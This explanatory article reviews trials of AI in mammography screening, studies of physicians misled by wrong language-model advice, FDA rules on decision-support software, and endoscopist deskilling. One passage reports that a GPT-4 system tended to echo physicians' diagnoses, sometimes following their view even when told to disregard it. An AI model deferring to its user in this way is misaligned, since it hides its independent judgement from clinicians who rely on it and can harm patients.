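The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates is 0.88, so many reports say that AI support cut interval cancers by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly uses the 12% figure to compare counts, 82 cases against 93. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. This wording treats the difference as an effect of the AI, which the trial did not demonstrate.

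MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out a result worse than standard care by more than a fixed margin. According to the registry entry in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, the trial would succeed if the interval-cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% above the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its target, since 1.18 is below 1.20. Showing a reduction would have required the whole interval to lie below 1.

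The difference is 11 women, and with counts of this size, chance alone would typically separate two equally good methods by about 13. The *p*-value of 0.41 means that a gap at least this large would appear about four times in ten if AI support made no difference. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also calls the 12% figure nonsignificant. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptive.

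Non-inferiority is still a valuable result when radiologists make 44% fewer readings. At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, AI support would cause about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. Whether a programme should accept that possibility to save labour is a value judgement, which the trial's designers made when they chose the 20% margin.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (*p* = 0.031), but the increase came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. The published percentages imply roughly 340 screen-detected cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group. If all 80 or so additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Some would probably have been found at the next screening round, and those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Others may never have caused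 harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. The European panel thinks benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but small invasive cancers can also grow slowly, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell whether the panel is right.

The results also come from a single reading unit with 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced. Twelve read at least 5,000 exams a year. Removing the second reader may be riskier in a programme whose readers are less practised.

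### The Spanish trial: two readers or none

The AITIC trial in Córdoba included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 and used the same version of Transpara, but it counted exams with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without any human reading. Two radiologists used AI support to read the exams that scored 8 to 10. The results appear in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026), and OncoDaily's summary under the same title gives more of the counts.

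The trial also applied standard double reading to every exam, so radiologists looked at every woman's images. They were already used to the software, since Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues had studied AI-supported double reading at the same unit in 2021 and 2022 (*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, 2023).

The software gave low scores to 19,917 exams, or 63.6%, and sent the other 11,384 to radiologists. The number of readings per exam follows directly from such shares. An exam counts as zero, one or two readings, and the average depends on how many exams fall in each group:

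| Arrangement | No reader | One reader | Two readers | Readings per exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |
| MASAI, as designed | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 |
| AITIC's AI strategy | 63.6% | 0% | 36.4% | 0.73 |

MASAI's interim analysis reported an average of 1.16 readings per exam with AI and 2.08 without, including readings at consensus meetings. MASAI saved almost one reading per exam by removing the second reader from most exams. AITIC saved more because it removed both readers from nearly two-thirds of exams, even though it kept two readers for a larger share of exams than MASAI did.

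About half the women had a conventional digital mammogram. The others had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a roughly three-dimensional image. The results differed between the two:

| Change with the AI strategy | Digital mammography (17,333 women) | Tomosynthesis (13,968 women) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | −62.1% | −65.5% | −63.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.6 | Stable | +1.0 (6.3 to 7.3) |
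| Recall rate, in percentage points | +1.3 | Stable | +0.7 (4.8% to 5.5%) |

Digital mammography therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain in detection and the rise in recalls. Overall, the AI strategy found 30 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women, most of whom did not have cancer. Recalls were 14.8% higher than with standard reading, which exceeded the trial's 5% limit, so the AI strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

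The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in exams that the software had scored as low-risk, which nobody would have read under the AI strategy. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a post by the company that makes Transpara, compares these 11 with the 54 that standard reading missed. Comparing all 24 with the 54 is fairer, because the AI strategy also missed the other 13. Those exams had scores of 8 to 10, so two radiologists read them with AI support but did not recall the women.

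All 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found were in exams that radiologists read, because an unread exam cannot lead to a recall. The improvement in detection is therefore a reason to give radiologists AI support, but not a reason to leave the low-scoring exams unread. Leaving those exams unread saved labour but missed up to 11 cancers.

### What the paired design leaves out

Because AITIC applied both strategies to the same women, chance differences between two groups could not distort the comparison. The 174 cancers that both strategies found favour neither, so the result depends on the 78 that only one found. A paired trial like this can detect a difference with far fewer women than a trial with two separate groups would need.

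The results include only cancers that at least one strategy found. If both overlooked a cancer, the woman received a normal result and the trial counted her as healthy. Standard reading found 79% of the 252 known cancers and the AI strategy found 90%, but these figures are not sensitivity as MASAI used the term. If both strategies had missed another 80 cancers, the shares would drop to 60% and 69%, though the AI strategy would still have found 30 more cancers than standard reading.

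Following the women for longer would reveal some of the cancers that both strategies missed, but not how many interval cancers would occur under the AI strategy alone. The 11 women with cancers in low-scoring exams also had standard reading, so doctors could diagnose them at once. Without standard reading, some of their cancers would probably have become interval cancers. MASAI could measure interval cancers under each method because each woman's images were read using only one.

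### When the software is wrong

Both trials compare entire screening workflows, and neither shows how a radiologist behaves when the software gives a low score to an exam with a visible cancer. Experiments with deliberately chosen cases provide some evidence of this.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings and deciding what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

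| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures probably overstate how much of this was deference, because the radiologists did not judge the same mammograms without suggestions. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists possible safeguards, such as showing the software's confidence score, explaining how it reached its suggestion and making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from the first two.

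In July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published a newer study that does include unaided readings. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial program. The program had failed to flag a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% alone and 39% with the program. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images.

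The program's false alarms had no such effect. In the 14 cases where it marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with the program and 21% without it. They evidently dismissed many of its wrong marks but were wrongly reassured when it left a cancer unmarked. This was a pilot study with few readers, and two-thirds of the cases contained cancer, a far higher share than in a screening clinic. Still, an unmarked cancer is the most important error when only one person reads a low-scoring exam.

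These experiments are compatible with MASAI's higher sensitivity. In earlier studies, the same software version gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening. If it flags 88 of 100 detectable cancers, and readers become 32 percentage points less likely to find the other 12, they miss about four more cancers. They still find more cancers overall if the software makes them more than about 4.4 percentage points more likely to find the 88. Average results can therefore improve while the few women whose cancers the software misses become worse off.

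### Protecting the woman with a low score

MASAI had several safeguards for exams that only one radiologist read. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and they could refer a doubtful case to a consensus meeting. They could also recall a woman because she had reported a lump, even if the software gave her images a low score. Exams the software failed to process went through standard reading.

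A weakness is that the radiologists knew from the start that an exam had a low score. A programme could hide the score until the radiologist had recorded a first judgement, but MASAI would also have had to mix its worklists, because exams for single reading were on a separate list. Another option is to use the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each exam without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send an exam to the consensus conference even if neither had selected it. This keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' judgement, but each exam still needs two readings.

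Under AITIC's strategy, only the software reads low-scoring exams. The rate of known cancers among these exams was low, at about one in 1,800, but it differed by type of imaging. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, a rate of about one in 1,000, compared with one in 5,400 for digital mammography. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few cancers, but they are a reason for caution with tomosynthesis. The European Society of Breast Imaging, in *ESR Essentials*, also considers the evidence on tomosynthesis limited.

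A single radiologist reading the low-scoring exams might find about six of the 11 cancers, since only one of the two readers in the standard strategy had spotted the cancer in ten of those cases. That is about 3,300 readings per cancer, a low yield but not much worse than the roughly 2,300 that programmes already accept for a second reader. The yield would be lower still if the low score made the radiologist less attentive.

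Checking a sample afterwards would help very little. If radiologists read 500 of the unread exams, there would be about a three-in-four chance of finding none of these cancers because the sample contained none. A programme would have to track interval cancers through a cancer registry instead, and the results would arrive a year or two after the missed cancers. The woman can't easily object either, because she receives a normal result and has no reason to doubt it. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and the other AITIC researchers say a programme needs automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software before it adopts such a workflow, according to Radiology Business's *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. The programme would also need another way to identify women who should not go through the workflow. AITIC excluded women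 with breast implants or symptoms, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

Monitoring has to begin again when the software changes, because an update can change which women get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* uses Norwegian data to compare the version that both trials used with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Under either version, more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer would have had only one reader in MASAI.

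### What programmes may do now

Using AI to support a radiologist is already lawful and increasingly common. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it, according to Lund University, and ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that some Danish programmes have too. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares double reading with and without AI among 463,094 women at 12 sites. Detection was 17.6% higher with AI, and recalls did not increase. However, radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of exams may have differed in other ways.

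A screening programme that copied AITIC's strategy of leaving exams unread would today be using Transpara outside its approved purpose. ScreenPoint Medical states that the software's clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration and its European certificate cover its use only as an aid for a physician who is reading the exam, not autonomous use. The company adds that nobody should base decisions about a patient on the software's analysis alone.

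Legal obstacles might remain in Europe even after new approval. The AI Act would not require a person to confirm each result, but the GDPR's ban on decisions by software alone could apply if a court found that a normal result significantly affects the woman.

In the United States, the choice between one reader and two rarely arises. UC San Diego's *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned comparison of 400,000 exams in which usual care is one radiologist working alone. The trial will randomly turn AI support on or off for each exam. Where one radiologist reads alone, there is no second reading to eliminate, and any large cut in the number of readings would leave some women with no human reader.

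## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

Clinical decision support software advises clinicians on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. In December 2016 the US 21st Century Cures Act removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, on condition that a human can review its advice. Companies can sell the exempt software without meeting the Food and Drug Administration's requirements for devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which programs qualify. It is not binding, but companies use it to predict how the agency will read the law.

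### A rule about being able to check

To qualify for the exemption, a program has to meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must advise health professionals, not patients. Its maker must also intend it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the recommendation. Mammography software cannot qualify because it analyses images. The exemption matters most for programs that work from text and test results. One of the guidance's examples is a program that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values.

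The FDA (2026) recommends that a program meet the review condition by telling the professional whom it is for, what data it needs, how its makers developed and tested it, and what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. A program for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check and automation bias increases under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the previous guidance, from 2022, drew criticism. According to the National Law Review, that version dealt with urgency mainly under the condition about advising professionals, and the FDA has now made it part of the review condition.

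All of this concerns what a professional could check. The guidance does not call for evidence that the professionals who use a program catch its mistakes, although it says some makers may need to run usability tests. The rule assumes that a doctor who can see the basis for advice will notice when the advice is bad. Several recent experiments are relevant to that assumption.

### Errors planted in half the cases

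*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a study, conducted between June and August 2025, in which researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models such as ChatGPT can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. For each case, they could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, and they could also use the usual reference works.

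Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of the six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
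|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given wrong advice named the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the three cases with planted errors. That would still be most of them, but almost 29 points below the other group, about twice the unadjusted difference across all six cases.

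Individual physicians probably differed a good deal in how often they followed wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, 42% of doctors in internal and emergency medicine gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received inaccurate advice, and 17% always rejected it.

### Is this automation bias?

In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the trial shows only the ordinary effect of wrong information. They say a physician would also do worse after reading a mislabelled blood test or hearing a colleague's mistaken opinion, and nobody would call that automation bias.

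The trial's design does not rule out this objection. The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. The physicians also did not record a diagnosis before they could see ChatGPT's, so nobody can count how many abandoned a correct one. To isolate automation bias, the researchers would have had to give other physicians the same errors and attribute them to a colleague or a textbook. Fluent, confident prose might make a language model more persuasive than either, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

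The remedy depends on why physicians follow wrong advice. If they defer because the advice comes from a machine, warning them about machines may help. If they cannot tell that the advice is wrong, they need better information about the case. The trial counts against the FDA's rule on either explanation, since the wrong advice lowered these physicians' scores even though they had reference works, training in critical evaluation and some time.

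Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose a scheme for when a physician should defer to the model, scrutinise its output or collaborate with it. This is more useful than telling physicians to be sceptical of everything, which would also lead them to reject good advice. The scheme is difficult to apply, because a hospital would need to know how accurate the model is for each kind of case, and a physician who has not yet made a diagnosis may not know what kind of case it is. When the physician defers, no human reviews the model's advice, so the evidence for its accuracy would have to be strong.

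### Advice that comes with sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the FDA's assumption, because the physicians could see what the advice was based on. The researchers built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own answer.

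The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Whether they resisted bad advice depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported it. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. No source could really have supported a wrong answer, but a passage could seem to if it covered the right disease or drug without establishing what the answer claimed.

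These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. The questions where a wrong answer seemed well supported may have been harder, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. No group saw the answers without the sources, so the study cannot show whether displaying them did more good than harm. The sources did have some use. Physicians who had answered wrongly switched to CORA's correct answer 77% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34% of the time when none did.

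On its own, CORA was wrong in 92 of the study's 736 decisions (12.5%), while the physicians' final answers were wrong in 128 (17.4%). Under-reliance caused more errors than deference. Physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the decisions in which CORA was wrong, but in 61 others they started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's correct one. The comparison favors CORA, however, because the researchers used only questions for which it had found evidence that it rated as sufficient.

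### Explanations in plain language

A program can also give its reasons in words. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, examined whether such explanations help. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiment. The researchers showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions each and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. All of them saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images, an explanation written by a language model, or nothing more.

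The prediction alone raised the accuracy of physicians' first-choice diagnoses by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference is not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 21 points worse with the explanation to 4 points better. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* nevertheless says that clinicians did best without an explanation. Written explanations did make physicians' confidence correspond more closely to whether they were right.

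Among 623 members of the public, who had the easier task of telling melanomas from moles, AI predictions with written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Predictions without explanations raised accuracy by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 points when wrong.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, but without help the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so there were very few correct answers that wrong advice could change. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* is therefore too generous in concluding that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians.

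The physicians also resisted a lot of good advice. The AI was right in roughly 80% of cases, but with its support their first-choice accuracy was about 33%. They therefore put its correct diagnosis first no more than about four times in ten, though they often listed it second or third. A better test of resistance to wrong advice would use cases that most physicians can diagnose unaided. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This suggests that expertise gives some protection, although the physicians' results are little help in estimating how much.

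### Training and warnings

Interest in training physicians to use AI grew partly out of a disappointing result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use an ordinary language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. One suggested explanation was that the physicians did not know how to write good prompts.

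A course in prompting may help physicians use good advice better, but recognising bad advice is a different skill. Every physician in the 2025 Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped, but wrong advice still misled some of them. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, based on older kinds of automation, that training cannot prevent automation bias. Some medical schools are starting earlier, with students. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then practised with a chatbot, and notes that research on automation bias at this stage is limited. A direct test would randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give both groups the same wrong advice.

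*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings instead. The trial, also from Pakistan, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating for each case's recommendation. This rating appeared as a number and a coloured traffic light, both based on the mean from three language models of different families.

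Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect is probably real, but it could be very small. Because the physicians saw both cues, the trial cannot show which of them worked. The overall score also does not show whether the warnings made physicians reject sound recommendations.

Qazi and colleagues suggest that warnings like these could preserve clinical judgement. But the traffic light is itself an AI opinion, so a physician who rejects a recommendation because of a red light is relying on three other models. This may still help, because models from different families are less likely to make identical mistakes. They will still share some mistakes, and a wrong recommendation will then get a green light. The physician might trust it more than if there were no light, just as physicians trusted CORA's wrong answers when the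 sources looked supportive.

The reliability of a red light also depends on how many recommendations are wrong. Suppose that a traffic light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 90% of red lights are justified. If 5% are wrong, only about a third of red lights are justified, and physicians may learn to ignore the warnings.

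### Whether the physician or the AI goes first

Another possible safeguard is to have the physician make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to collaborate with clinicians. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group wrote their own analysis first, pasted it into the system with the case, and could revise their answers after reading the AI's. The system also produced a comparison of the two analyses, with criticisms of each suggested diagnosis.

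Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect the patient.

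This result is weak evidence against making physicians judge first. Judging first is meant to protect against bad advice, and the trial contained too little bad advice to test that protection. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 90% or 87% (the paper gives both figures), higher than either group of physicians, so a physician who followed it too closely was usually following good advice.

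The trial also showed a problem with consulting the AI after the physician has made a diagnosis. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% of the time when it was not. Language models tend to agree with their users, and this one sometimes followed the physician's view even when told to disregard it. Physicians who judged first formed an independent opinion, but the AI's opinion was then influenced by theirs. A hospital could avoid this by sending the model the case without the physician's answer.

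After reading the AI's opinion, physicians improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. In a separate trial, Goh, Bunning and colleagues mainly studied this kind of revision (*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*).

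*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear photographs, shows that clinicians can benefit from revising their diagnoses when the advice is very good. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. Clinicians who disagreed with it accepted its recommendation 79% of the time, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, only 32% of their final diagnoses were correct. Senior specialists rejected its recommendations more often than junior doctors did, but even they were right in fewer than half of those cases.

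Xu and colleagues also varied whether physicians saw the AI's view first, and their AI was wrong in about a fifth of cases. Final accuracy was again similar. But among physicians who received written explanations, showing the AI's view first raised by 19 percentage points the share who never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The paper calls such people "deferential".

That finding is weaker than it sounds. The experiment had eight conditions with about 19 physicians in each, so 19 percentage points is only three or four people. The label also applies to physicians who could not have diagnosed the condition on their own. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, a physician who ignored the AI would still have about a three in four chance of misdiagnosing all of the two or three wrong-advice cases.

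The argument for having physicians make their own judgment before seeing the model's advice therefore rests more on the general evidence about automation bias than on better final scores in these two experiments. Judging first also lets a hospital measure how much its physicians defer to the model.

### When patients' results contradict the AI

Physicians at work can also learn from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether seeing these outcomes would expose a useless AI. In two experiments, 223 physicians imagined treating a fictitious disease with a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified each of 60 patients as having high or low sensitivity to the drug, but its labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

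| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Share treated: "high" and "low" patients | 89% and 56% | 78% and 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug, 0 to 100: "high" and "low" patients | 69.5 and 51 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 for both | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 65% of "high" patients and 48% of "low" patients would recover, but only because more "high" patients received the drug. A physician could see that the labels were uninformative only by comparing treated patients across the two groups.

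This cannot explain the second experiment, in which about 70% of both groups recovered whether or not the physicians treated them. Here the physicians also credited the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. On average, they left only six or seven of the 30 "high" patients untreated, so they had few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones.

The physicians trusted the AI moderately, rating its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 in the first experiment, the only one that included this question. Those who rated it higher did not follow its labels more closely.

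The physicians' decisions can reasonably be defended, because they knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and following a classification is sensible when there is no other information. But this doesn't excuse their final ratings of the drug, which they could have based on the 60 results they had seen. The experiments do not show that an AI label misleads physicians more than any other label would. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, in experiments that did not attribute the classification to an AI. This gives some support to the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that wrong information misleads people whatever its source.

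### From written cases to patients

In a written case, somebody has already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and selected the relevant findings. In a clinic the physician does this work, and the quality of the AI's advice depends on what the physician tells it. If the physician never asks about a recent journey abroad, both may miss a tropical infection, and checking the AI's reasoning will not reveal the omission. Everett and colleagues add that written cases may favour language models, because their training text often includes similar cases.

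The errors in the two Pakistani trials were also artificial. In the first, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers deliberately inserted them, although the registry entry uses the term "hallucinations", which usually means falsehoods that a model produces by itself. A model's own errors may be harder to spot, particularly if they tend to occur in cases that physicians also find difficult.

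Half the cases in the error groups contained a mistake, so the physicians may have checked more carefully than they would at work, as reviewers may in a forced-error test. Unlike a written case, ordinary practice also gives physicians chances to correct a wrong diagnosis. A laboratory result may contradict it, a colleague may question it, or the patient may fail to improve and come back. The 14-point difference is therefore good evidence that wrong advice can worsen a diagnosis, but it is not an estimate of how many patients such advice would harm.

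Researchers cannot ethically give physicians deliberately wrong advice about real patients, so a more realistic test would have to use simulated patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial with simulated patients in which an AI listened to the consultation and made suggestions while the physician was still gathering information. Adding deliberate errors to such suggestions would show whether physicians still ask the question that could prove the AI wrong.

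## Endoscopists after months of working with AI

Many endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, now use AI for months or years, compared with an hour or so for physicians in experiments with written cases. That is long enough for endoscopists' own abilities to change. In 2025 a Polish study reported that after about three months of regularly using AI, experienced endoscopists found fewer growths when working without it than they had before. Studies in Norway and Japan have not found the same decline.

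### What the doctor and the software look for

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining on a screen while withdrawing it. The aim is often to find polyps (small growths) and remove any that are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers, but the rate also depends on patients, because men and older people have more adenomas.

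The software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor has to dismiss boxes around harmless spots, such as reflections of light, and find polyps that have no box. An unmarked polyp is an AI error, so the catch rate here is the share of unmarked polyps that the doctor finds.

Experts disagree about how much the boxes help. Randomised trials have mostly found higher detection with AI, while studies of everyday practice often have not. *Artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Olabintan, Fearnley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel convened by the *British Medical Journal* weakly recommended against routine use in 2025, while the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) weakly recommended it and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation.

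### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres installed AI software in late 2021. It excludes each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation. The centres had joined a randomised trial of AI. Once installed, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

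| | Before AI arrived | After, software off | After, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The main comparison covers the 1,443 patients examined without AI. The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patient's sex, age group and symptoms, and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

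A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Budzyń and colleagues were more cautious in their reply to letters about the study, describing it as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result.

### Other explanations for the fall

The patients changed between the two periods, but the known changes seem too small to explain the result. Their median age fell from 62 to 59. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to produce a six-point fall in detection. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection slightly. Unknown differences are a bigger concern, because the records did not include the reason for the colonoscopy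 for more than a third of the patients.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to treat people on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors may have paid less attention to each one, as Rosenbluth suggests in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*. But the study did not count screening colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload probably rose less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did. The change in patients may matter more, because those from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas.

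Another reason for doubt is that detection with the software on was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Detection could have fallen both with and without the software because the patients had fewer adenomas. It could also have fallen because the doctors had begun to search less carefully whether or not the software was on, and the software made up for only part of the loss.

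Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in randomised trials by making doctors perform worse in the comparison group. Their own data offer little support for this. Detection was 13% higher with the software on than with it off in the same period, a smaller gain than the roughly 20% in a randomised trial of the same software. Their sample was too small to rule out a larger effect.

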